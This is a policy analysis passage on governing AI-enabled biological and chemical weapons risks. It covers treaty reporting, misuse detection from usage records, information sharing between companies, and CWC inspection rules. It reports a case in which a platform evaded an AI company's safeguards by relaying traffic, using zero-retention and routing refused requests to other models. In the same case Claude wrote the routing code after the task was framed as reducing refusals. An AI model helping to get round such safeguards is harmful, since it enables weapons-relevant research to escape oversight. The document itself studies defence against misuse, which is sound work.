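A 1540 report is mostly a list of laws, so an AI model would appear only if a law covered it. A country that put certain biological design software on its export control list, for example, could cite the new rule. Readers would learn that the country controls such software, but not who makes it or what it can do. The reports could still be an easy way to find out which governments have any rules on exporting dangerous models.

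### Who reports and who doesn't

The participation figures come from *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a 2026 paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its BWC figures are from a July 2025 ISU paper, and its Resolution 1540 figures are from a 2022 UN review.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BWC members | 189 | 100% |
| Reported every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
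| Reported in some years since 2020 | 76 | 40% |
| Reported only before 2020 | 18 | 10% |
| Never reported | 35 | 19% |
| UN members | 193 | 100% |
| Sent a first 1540 report | 185 | 96% |
| Added information later | 124 | 64% |
| Sent a voluntary action plan | 38 | 20% |

Since 2020, 136 BWC members have reported at least once. This is an improvement, because fewer than half of the members reported in any single year before 2021.

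Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps more to weak capacity than to political resistance. Contact points depend on information that other ministries own, staff change jobs, and the next official may not know where last year's figures came from. Seventy-six states report in some years but not others, which supports this explanation, because a government that opposed the system on principle would have little reason to report at all.

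Staff shortages only partly explain why 35 countries have never submitted a CBM. All but eight UN members have sent the Security Council a 1540 report, so most of those 35 must have written at least one. They apparently can report when the duty is binding and comes up once. A small ministry can easily put off a voluntary form that is due every April and that few people seem to read, so the missing CBMs also reflect a decision about what staff should work on.

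For monitoring AI, missing reports may matter less than vague ones. A country that lacks an official to fill in a form is unlikely to be training advanced models for biodefence. The governments most likely to do so have well-staffed ministries, so a lack of staff can't explain their vague answers. The number of submissions also doesn't measure their quality. *BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the reports have done little to increase confidence in compliance, partly because of doubts about whether they are complete and accurate.

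### Using AI to prepare and read the reports

AI could reduce the paperwork. Smith and colleagues suggest that a government connect a secure language model to its own laws, licensing records and earlier reports. The model could draft answers and flag a laboratory that appeared in last year's report but not in this year's. An official would check the draft before sending it. Smith and colleagues found no case so far of anyone using AI for CBMs or 1540 reports, and they warn that officials who rely on it may know less about the data they sign off on.

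The OPCW's expert group on AI, whose 15 members worked through 2025, made a similar proposal for the receiving end. In its March 2026 report, the OPCW group recommended that the organisation's staff build or buy an AI system for processing declarations, which would work in stages:

1. It converts old and new declarations into machine-readable text and translates them, while preserving the originals.
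2. It extracts the relevant facts and puts them into a standard structure.
3. An expert reviews each record, corrects it and approves it.
4. The system stores the result in a secure, searchable database that keeps a trace of every change.

The group also wants the OPCW to examine whether AI could detect inconsistencies or anomalies in declarations. This might help find errors that are hard to see in a single document, such as reported output that no longer fits a plant's reported purchases. It wouldn't help find a laboratory that a government has never declared. None of the group's 16 recommendations would require members to declare AI models, so the new system would speed up the review of declarations without adding to what members must report.

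Another recommendation is for the OPCW to pair countries that have advanced AI capabilities with countries that are starting to develop them. The partnerships would include training, technical help and exchanges of experience. They could help a small national authority clean up its records and recognise suspicious uses of AI, but they could also leave it dependent on another government's software. A cautious country may also hesitate to give a foreign partner access to its industrial data. Training local staff to run tools they control would avoid most of these problems.

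### An AI page for the biodefence form

BWC members could report their most sensitive models by adding one page to Form A. The page below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

**Form A, part 2 (iv): AI models in biological defence programmes**

*Complete one page for each model that the programme trained, fine-tuned or paid for last year to predict or design properties of pathogens or toxins. Include general-purpose models that the programme uses with weaker safeguards than the public version has.*

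| Item | Question | An answer that is true but useless |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What does the model predict or design, and which protective need does this serve? | "Research in support of biodefence" |
| Training data | Which types of data and groups of organisms did the developers use? Did they include unpublished measurements? | "Biological data from various sources" |
| Responsible body | Which institute runs the model, who pays for it and which contractors work on it? | "Ministry of Defence" |
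| Tests | Which dangerous capabilities did testers look for, who were the testers, and did any result cross a threshold fixed in advance? | "Testing followed national procedures" |
| Safeguards | What kinds of protection prevent misuse and theft? | "Appropriate measures are in place" |
| Access | Which groups can use the model or hold a copy? | "Authorised users only" |

The instructions cover pathogens of animals and plants as well as people. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues for measures that cover threats to agriculture and materiel, not only threats enabled by AI.

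The page leaves out test questions, scores for individual tasks, the model's outputs and details of any failed safeguard. Some governments publish their CBMs, and even an unpublished report goes to 188 other countries, so the page has to be safe for hostile readers to see. These omissions mean that no reader can tell from the page how capable the model is. The page also excludes university and company models outside the biodefence programme, which national reporting rules would have to cover. Chemical models are excluded because they fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

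A government could give all six useless answers without lying. The simplest way to spot a useless answer is to ask whether it could describe any model in any country, as "authorised users only" could. An answer such as "forty staff at two institutes, with no copies abroad" is specific enough that another government could ask about it the next year.

Readers can also compare a government's answers about its models with the rest of Form A, where governments already list their biodefence facilities' published papers and the scientific disciplines of their staff. If an institute publishes three papers on protein design and hires computational biologists, but its government reports no models, a reader has a reason to ask why. The answers may also be inconsistent with one another. For example, a model for spotting outbreaks in hospital records shouldn't need unpublished measurements of how well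 a virus spreads. A description that stays identical for five years while the programme's budget triples is probably out of date.

None of this proves bad faith, because the official who filled in the page may never have met the scientists who built the model. The BWC lets members consult one another and request clarification, and asking will often be enough to show whether an official made a mistake or the government is being evasive. A government that carefully prepares a false story would still pass these comparisons.

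### The BWC Working Group

Members would have to agree by consensus to add such a page. The working group they agreed in 2022 to set up has been discussing the CBMs since 2023, along with scientific advice, technical cooperation and other subjects. Its mandate ends in December 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) treats governments' weak capacity to complete their confidence-building measure (CBM) reports as the main problem with the CBMs. Under the draft, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) would run training courses, improve the online forms and set up a network of experts to help governments complete them. Countries that struggle could send partial reports and add to them over time. The ISU would also compile factual information from the reports so that members could see overall trends, which governments now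 have to work out for themselves.

The draft's transparency section does not mention AI, but it would let members revise the forms' questions and adopt new ones, which could cover AI. Members would start a review of the forms at the next review conference, in 2027, and repeat it every five years. The draft also encourages voluntary activities beyond the forms but states that they are no substitute for verification.

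If members approved an AI page at the 2027 conference, they could submit the first answers in April 2028. If they only began discussing it there and left the decision to the next conference, in 2032, the first answers would come in 2033. Evo 2, ESM3 and the other models in use today will be obsolete by then. The page would therefore need questions about purpose and capability that do not depend on any particular kind of software.

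#### A mechanism for scientific advice

Unlike the CWC, the BWC has no permanent body that follows developments in science. The draft would create one with three parts. A Review Group, open to one expert from every member, would broadly assess topics that the members choose. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would turn this assessment into findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions and bring in outside specialists, for example from AI companies, as long as those specialists are citizens of BWC members.

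The experts would serve as individuals and have no power over policy. They could tell members that a new type of biological model deserved attention, but they could not demand information from its developer. They would work by consensus, but the draft requires their reports to include minority views. One expert therefore could not easily keep a warning out of a report, though a long argument could delay it.

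For AI, the timing of reports may matter most, because reporting only every five years would be too slow to keep up with it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes a disagreement in August over whether the experts should report every year or only to the five-yearly conferences. Delegates settled on yearly reports from the Review Group, with a compilation every five years.

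#### From half the text to nearly all of it

Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft by the close of the December 2025 session, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5%. That figure slightly overstates the progress, because the remaining text contains the hardest disputes and no paragraph is final until members accept the whole document.

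Delegates settled the CBM section on the last afternoon in August. Russia had wanted members to consider existing proposals, including its own for reports on military laboratories abroad, while others emphasized voluntary measures. Peru drafted a compromise. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, Australia at first asked for more time because its small delegation could not be in every room at once, but it later withdrew its objection. Some delegations had only one person for five parallel groups. If Australia struggles to follow the talks, SIPRI's argument about capacity looks more plausible for much poorer countries.

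### The dispute over technology transfers

The text on trade is the most difficult. Article III of the BWC forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and exporting countries cite it when they refuse to license a sale. Article X gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and importing countries cite it when they object to a refusal. Past review conferences endorsed both positions, calling for effective export controls but also saying that members should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers.

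Importing countries want a way to challenge export refusals, while exporting countries want to keep the final decision because they may hold intelligence about a buyer that they can't share. In August, India brought the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany together in a small room with Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China, who were on the other side of the dispute. They agreed on a paragraph on transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but left part of the text beneath it open.

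The draft would create an advisory group on technical cooperation, but delegates could not agree on whether the group "may", "should" or "will" report on how well cooperation is working. The United States and Germany preferred "may", and Iran wanted "will". Cuba also wanted members to share information about "obstacles" to cooperation, not just "challenges". In this case, the exporting countries worried about what a report might imply.

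This exchange helps explain a wider objection from developing states, that reporting without access to technology is one-sided. A country may describe its laboratories to everyone, including its rivals, and still have an exporter refuse to sell it equipment for making vaccines. AI could strengthen this objection. A public health institute might have to describe its models to governments whose companies won't sell it advanced chips, and whose data rules or vetting procedures keep it from using the best biological tools.

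Exporting states can reply that members owe one another compliance with the weapons ban whether or not they trade. A country's reports on biodefence also benefit its neighbours, many of them developing states, which would be in the most danger from a secret programme. And openness may make trade easier, because a licensing officer who knows what a laboratory does has less reason to refuse it a shipment.

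The last point would be stronger if exporters acted on it. No governments promise to treat buyers more favorably if their countries submit complete CBMs, and the draft contains no request that they do so. It instead includes a cooperation fund, with a 20-country steering group to recommend projects. Members first discussed paying for the fund from their compulsory dues, but made contributions voluntary as they sought consensus. The United States still opposed accepting money from donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute without EU money.

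Developing states therefore have some reason to doubt that more reporting will bring them more technology. A better offer for AI would link the two in practice, for example by giving countries that complete an AI page help with testing their models or faster vetting for access to restricted tools. This would place little burden on exporters, who would keep control over individual sales.

### The final session

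The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Its outcome was still uncertain when delegates arrived. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify compliance.

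The draft would create the science body and the cooperation mechanism. On compliance, it would only set up another working group to consider verification measures, and that group might not finish until the 2032 conference. If delegates adopt the report, it goes to the 2027 review conference for a decision. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, has urged delegates to word it so that the conference can put parts of it into effect immediately.

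A single delegation can block adoption of the draft. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two that had objected in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also withheld agreement on several points, including the choice of experts.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought members would then be back where they were in 2021 and would not repeat the effort. Some delegates were already asking privately whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could provide a basis for scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators could avoid the quarrel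 over technology transfers, but developing states would have less to gain from taking part.

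## Detecting misuse from records of use and passing warnings on

Governments report to one another once a year at most, and each decides what to include. Companies that sell AI services, laboratory time and synthetic DNA have another kind of evidence in their records of what customers do. An authority might use these records to detect a weapons project while the work is still being done only on computers. But each company sees only part of a project, and most customers who look suspicious are honest scientists.

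### The records a project leaves

A front company could claim to develop vaccines. An employee could open a chatbot account, plan experiments with the model's help, send some of the work to a cloud laboratory and order DNA and chemicals from suppliers. The chatbot provider, the laboratory and the suppliers would each have a record of their part.

| Record | Who holds it | How long | Who may receive it |
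|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and identity checks | AI company | As its own terms and privacy law allow | In the US, other companies fairly freely, but the government only on a legal demand or under an exception |
| Model queries | AI company | Depends on the contract, and some customers' queries are never stored | Others with the customer's consent, or authorities in an emergency or on a legal demand |
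| Cloud laboratory jobs | Laboratory operator | Depends on the contract, but usually five years for controlled exports from the US or EU | Depends on the contract, but export authorities can demand records of controlled exports |
| DNA orders | Supplier and its screening company | At least eight years for suppliers certified under a new US policy | US authorities, who must be told of flagged orders |
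| Chemical orders | Supplier and carrier | Usually five years for controlled exports | Export authorities, and the national CWC authority for scheduled chemicals |

The White House issued the DNA policy on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

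AI companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep records of use. Some customers use a zero-retention service, which stores none of their queries. If someone designed a protein with a chatbot in 2027 and ordered the DNA for it in 2029, investigators might find a complete record of the order but no record of the conversation.

US law treats the content of messages differently from account details. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops communications providers from disclosing customers' messages, with exceptions for consent, for protecting the provider's rights or property, and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A provider may give account details to another company, but it needs a legal demand or an exception to give them to the government. It isn't clear how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. Where it does, the emergency exception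 fits an attack planned for next week much better than a worrying grant application for research that may be years away from harming anyone.

In the European Union, a company needs a legal ground each time it passes on personal data. Preventing misuse can qualify as a legitimate interest if it outweighs the customer's own interests, though stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences.

Cloud laboratories could keep very good records because customers send their instructions in digital form, but the OPCW group noted that this depends on how each system is designed and run. The group cited a RAND study that identified only 15 organisations offering such services, so an authority could contact all of them. There are far more chemical suppliers, and no equivalent of the DNA policy covers a small order of an unlisted chemical.

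### A grant application and what lay behind it

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on changes that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade immunity. Vaccine developers might have good reasons for such work, but Anthropic investigated because the application presented the researchers as civilians while planning the experiments at a military institute.

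The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through the United States to hide its origin and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. It also sent requests that Claude was likely to refuse to a competitor's model, so Anthropic's records did not include the most sensitive questions.

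Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. The operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote most of the code for this change after the developer presented the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

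Anthropic does not report what the other companies did with the warning. Their response mattered more than the ban because they could see the questions that Claude never received. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes how people who misuse AI seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work.

### Models that leave no record

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no provider has a record of their queries. The website that hosted the model may have a download log, but this covers everyone who took a copy and does not record what they did with it. A careful user can also divide work between a private model and a hosted one. In one of Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons, a researcher in China ran a private model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could see only the work done with Claude.

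Such a user may first become visible when ordering materials. For DNA, the new US policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. But many laboratories already have older machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who points out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take these back. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

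Records of use are more promising against small groups, which have to buy most of what they need, than against a well-equipped government, which can do without outside orders.

### The OPCW group's four indicators

Officials and companies also need to know what to look for in the records they do have. In March 2026 the OPCW's expert group recommended that the organisation develop a list of signs of AI misuse, perhaps through workshops with experts from member states. The group suggested four indicators, each of which has an obvious innocent explanation.

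| Proposed indicator | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Someone acquires or makes scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate context | A laboratory is developing an antidote or a detector and never told the supplier why it needs the chemical |
| A user's queries on a synthesis-planning platform follow an unusual pattern | A student is learning the software, or an AI agent is automatically trying hundreds of variations |
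| Someone sends sensitive queries through an anonymised connection | A drug company is hiding an unpatented project from competitors |
| Someone rapidly makes and tests new precursors or intermediates, the substances used on the way to a final product | A medicinal chemist is working through a family of drug candidates |

The group based these indicators on published reviews and draft US guidance and cited no test on real customers' records, so nobody knows how often honest chemists would trigger them. A few willing companies could find out by applying the indicators to a month of old records and investigating a sample of the matches.

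The group also wants the list to cover unintentional misuse, such as a mistake by someone with too little training. In that case, an authority might only need to call the user. A published list should be general, because exact thresholds would help a careful user stay below them.

### Why most alarms are false

In a hypothetical example, an AI company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to people trying to develop a weapon. Its detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Even at these rates, it produces 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

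A second company then checks the flagged customers against its own records. Its signal catches 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. If its mistakes are independent of the first company's, about 14 misusers and 10 innocent people remain flagged.

But the mistakes may well be related, because a toxicologist who asks one chatbot about poisons probably asks another too. If half of the people the first company wrongly flags also trigger the second signal, 500 innocent people will still be flagged.

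| Signals used | Misusers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company alone | 18 | About 1,000 | Under 2% |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | About 14 | 10 | 59% |
| Both, with half the false alarms shared | About 14 | 500 | Under 3% |

The reason is easier to see in odds. At the start, the odds that an account belongs to a misuser are about 1 to 50,000. Each signal changes them as follows:

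new odds = old odds × (share of misusers flagged ÷ share of innocent people flagged)

The first detector multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 56. An independent second signal multiplies them by another 80, to about 1.4 to 1. The overlapping signal multiplies them by only 1.6, because it flags 80% of the remaining misusers but also 50% of the remaining innocent people. For most final alarms to be correct, the second signal could flag no more than about 14 of the 1,000 remaining innocent people.

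An authority would therefore gain little by asking two AI companies to compare lists of customers who ask about toxins. Even DNA orders may add less than they seem to, since a vaccine researcher who asks about a virus will often order parts of it as well. When a customer asks about a worrying subject, it would be more useful to check whether their institute exists, whether its biosafety officer knows about the project, and whether the goods are going to a laboratory. A real toxicologist should pass these checks easily.

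Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own cases. Its classifiers largely allowed two projects on venoms and toxins because the same research could lead to painkillers or poisons. The company now thinks it needs information about accounts and institutions to judge whether users are legitimate, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

Facts about the customer, such as a hidden location, can mislead too. Every scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A hidden location in such a country is therefore good evidence that someone broke Anthropic's access rules, but weak evidence of a weapons project.

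The calculation also assumes that each account belongs to one person whom both companies can recognise. In another of Anthropic's cases, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application on viruses related to smallpox. A warning about that account would have cast suspicion on all of those customers. Someone misusing AI who gives each company a different name would not produce a match.

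A detector can be useful inside one company even if less than 2% of its alarms are correct. Spending two hours reviewing each of the 1,018 alarms would take about one person-year, and the 1,000 innocent customers might never know about it. But if the company sent all the names to its competitors, DNA suppliers and the police, many of those innocent customers could lose access to research tools. Companies should therefore review alarms themselves before passing anything on.

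### What the existing exchanges have carried

#### The Frontier Model Forum

The main exchange between AI companies dates from March 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share some safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: flaws in models and safeguards, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities, including those related to chemical and biological weapons. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

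In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* partly answered this in February 2026, reporting that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use biology questions. It did not disclose how many warnings members had sent or whether any concerned a particular user.

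The agreement may not cover a warning about a suspicious scientist. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. The platform in the chikungunya case probably counts as a threat because it evaded regional blocks, but a scientist with an ordinary account in a permitted country could ask the same questions without meeting the definition.

The exchange can apparently carry information about customers who break the rules, at least when the companies' own interests are at stake. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum from April 2026 to share signs that Chinese developers were copying their models. This evidence is secondhand, but a similar channel for biology would not be a large technical step.

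In May 2026 the Forum was still working to include other AI companies and exploring how to share information with governments. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary exchanges suit near misses and early signs better than formal incident reports do. Such exchanges could help fill a gap in the US state laws, which appear not to require companies to report misuse they stopped in time. But DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories do not belong to the Forum, so it lacks some of the records that would best complement those of its members.

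#### Published misuse reports

Anthropic believes its September report was the first in which any private company publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The report had no separate section on chemical weapons. The closest cases were the two on venoms and toxins, which the biological and chemical weapons treaties both partly cover.

The public version of the report described patterns of behaviour but withheld the names of institutions, their countries and most scientific details. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it feared that identifying them could put them in danger. Other companies could learn from the report to look for relay platforms, but only those that received Anthropic's private warnings could check whether they had the same customers.

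In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former senior US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in the same article that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. The evidence supports Klein's more cautious account. A military institute that studies a dangerous virus should be questioned, but it may be working on a vaccine for its soldiers.

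Companies also make these judgements without much outside control. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Ortutay, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, 2026). An independent reviewer with access to the full files could at least check whether a company treats similar scientists in different countries the same way.

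#### Plans for DNA suppliers

Under the new US policy, approved screening companies will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and DNA suppliers will report to the government any concerns they cannot resolve. NTI's account of the policy mentions no duty for suppliers to compare customer information with each other, so a buyer whom one company refuses might still try another.

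A buyer could also divide an order among several suppliers so that no single part looks dangerous. Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this objection to the policy. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asked for complete order records so that investigators could trace a threat even when no single sequence would have raised concern. These records would help after an attack or the discovery of a threat, but would not by themselves stop suppliers from filling a divided order.

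A Senate bill, S. 3741, would try to catch such orders in advance. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, suppliers would have to verify each customer and use privacy-protecting methods to screen for orders divided among companies. The summary describes comparing orders between suppliers but does not mention a shared list of customers who failed the checks. A supplier that turned someone away for using a false identity might therefore have no way to warn the others.

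The House of Representatives has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which was introduced on 31 August 2026 and then went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote in November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version quickly. The November policy covers only buyers with federal research money, whereas NTI's version would cover every supplier that sells to US or foreign customers.

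Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US screening standards to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Separate national systems would still leave a gap if they could not compare flagged orders with one another.

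### Obstacles to sharing

#### Privacy

Queries can reveal a patient's diagnosis or a drug company's secrets. People who learn that any worrying question might reach the police may stop asking about household poisons. Companies can reduce these harms by first sharing a few account details and a general reason for concern, then releasing the conversation only if the recipient finds a match and has a legal right to see it. Cryptographic methods can let two companies find entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

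Relay accounts make this harder because one suspect's records may be mixed with those of many other people. Anthropic found that some Chinese AI companies had passed their own users' requests to Claude, along with names, email addresses and company data. Most of those users probably did not know that Anthropic could see their information. An investigator who asked for all the records from such an account would collect a lot of information unrelated to the case.

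#### Liability

A scientist who loses a job or a supply of DNA because of a false warning may sue the sender. A company may also fear that telling others about misuse will bring a penalty from a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants information-sharing arrangements that do not accidentally trigger formal reporting duties.

A company could put an embarrassing failure into a confidential exchange and then claim that regulators may no longer ask about it. To prevent this, a law could protect the act of sending a warning in good faith without protecting the facts in it. The company would still have to report any incident that it would have had to report without the exchange.

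The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for sharing warnings. It protected companies from lawsuits when they shared signs of cyberattacks under its rules, which included removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Suspicious biology questions do not count as signs of a cyberattack, so similar protection for sharing them would need a separate law.

#### Competition law

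Competition law restricts agreements between rivals. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

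The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not warnings about customers. A warning that an account may belong to a weapons developer neither sets a price nor delays a product. The legal risk would be greater if several companies agreed to refuse a customer, since this could look like a boycott. Each recipient should therefore investigate and decide for itself, which also helps protect against false alarms.

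Official guidance may be enough to ease antitrust concerns without a formal exemption. In a November survey reported in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance in 2014, telling companies that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. In a similar statement on biological and chemical misuse, regulators could specify which customer details companies may share and warn them to leave out prices and product plans.

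#### Distrust between states

Warnings are hardest to pass between rival governments. If an American company suspects a foreign military institute of misuse, telling that institute's government may alert the people responsible, but telling only the US government may convince the other government that American AI companies work for US intelligence. Anthropic's search concentrated on adversarial states, so it could not show whether similar research was taking place in friendly ones.

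Governments have more reason to cooperate against private groups. A state usually wants to know about a suspected poisoner on its territory, even if the warning comes from a rival. The OPCW could start by helping members' national authorities agree on contacts and a common form for such cases. Suspicions about a government's own programme would need a different route, such as the consultations the weapons treaties allow.

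### The minimum content of a useful warning

The Frontier Model Forum warns against "low-value noise", information without context or a clear link to any decision. A warning therefore needs enough detail for the recipient to look for a match and judge how serious the case is. The example below is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when | From 3 to 20 May, a customer repeatedly asked for help with making an animal virus more transmissible |
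| Who was involved | The email address, payment details and claimed institute, with a note that only the payment details have been verified |
| Grounds for concern | The subject of the questions, and the institute's statement that it does not employ this person |
| Confidence, and the best innocent explanation | Moderate: the customer may be a visiting vaccine researcher missing from the staff list |
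| Action so far | The sender suspended the account on 21 May and told the national authority |
| What the recipient should do | Check for the same customer and ask the institute's biosafety officer about any order, but do not refuse service because of this warning alone |
| Contact and expiry | A named person available at all hours, and deletion after twelve months unless the sender renews the warning |

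If a warning includes the grounds for concern, the recipient can judge whether its own evidence is independent and avoid counting the same suspicion twice. Without those grounds, a DNA supplier warned by two companies that both heard a suspicion from a third might treat one false alarm as two separate reasons to refuse an order.

The warning should leave out the model's answers and any technical content that the recipient does not need. It should not reveal which supplier accepted a dangerous order, except to those who can correct the problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want disclosures to leave people with bad intentions unsure which suppliers might accept such an order.

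Recipients of a warning should tell the sender what they found, including when the customer turned out to be a toxicologist doing legitimate work. If the warning was wrong, the sender can then tell everyone who received it and restore the customer's account. After a few hundred such replies, the companies would also know how often their warnings are wrong, which they can now only guess.

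## Checking facts without full disclosure

A warning about a customer or a state's yearly report is more useful if someone can check it. Handing over the model, the records of its use and the test questions would be the simplest way to allow this, but it would spread dangerous information and expose trade secrets. OPCW inspectors have dealt with a similar problem since the CWC came into force in 1997. They need to see enough of a chemical plant to rule out weapons work without learning how the company makes its products.

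### The CWC's confidentiality rules

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the treaty's confidentiality rules. The organisation may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about its territory.

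In May 1997 the OPCW (1997) added a policy with a system for classifying documents. Under OPCW guidance (2008), an item's sensitivity depends on how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone.

The storage rules would be especially useful for AI. The OPCW keeps confidential information at its own premises, but photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked at that plant. Where possible, staff also handle information in a form that doesn't identify the plant. An AI authority could likewise leave a developer's logs with the developer and keep only its own conclusions, so that spies would have much less to steal from the authority.

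The annex gives companies little recourse if their confidential information leaks. The director-general can punish staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity, but the OPCW itself is not liable for their breaches. If staff leaked a drug company's unpatented molecule, the company would have no claim against the organisation. AI developers would probably ask for better terms.

### One inspection, step by step

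UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) describes how a routine inspection works. UKNA is the UK National Authority, the British government office responsible for the treaty. If the OPCW chooses a plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical, the company gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors usually arrive, and British officials escort them throughout.

The company first briefs the inspectors about the site. It gives them a room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave. They tour the plant, question the staff and watch any operations they want, but they don't touch the equipment. They then compare the company's declarations with its original records for the previous three years. The amount of a chemical that the plant made or bought should match the amount it used, sold, lost or still has in stock.

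Throughout the visit, the company can use managed access, limiting what inspectors see while still letting them answer the question that prompted the visit. It may remove unrelated papers, cover equipment, log off computers or restrict a sensitive area to one or two inspectors. It can also let the inspectors choose a few buildings or files at random instead of showing them everything.

At the end of the inspection, the company reviews a draft of the report, which contains only facts relevant to compliance, and can point out errors or business secrets. British officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent.

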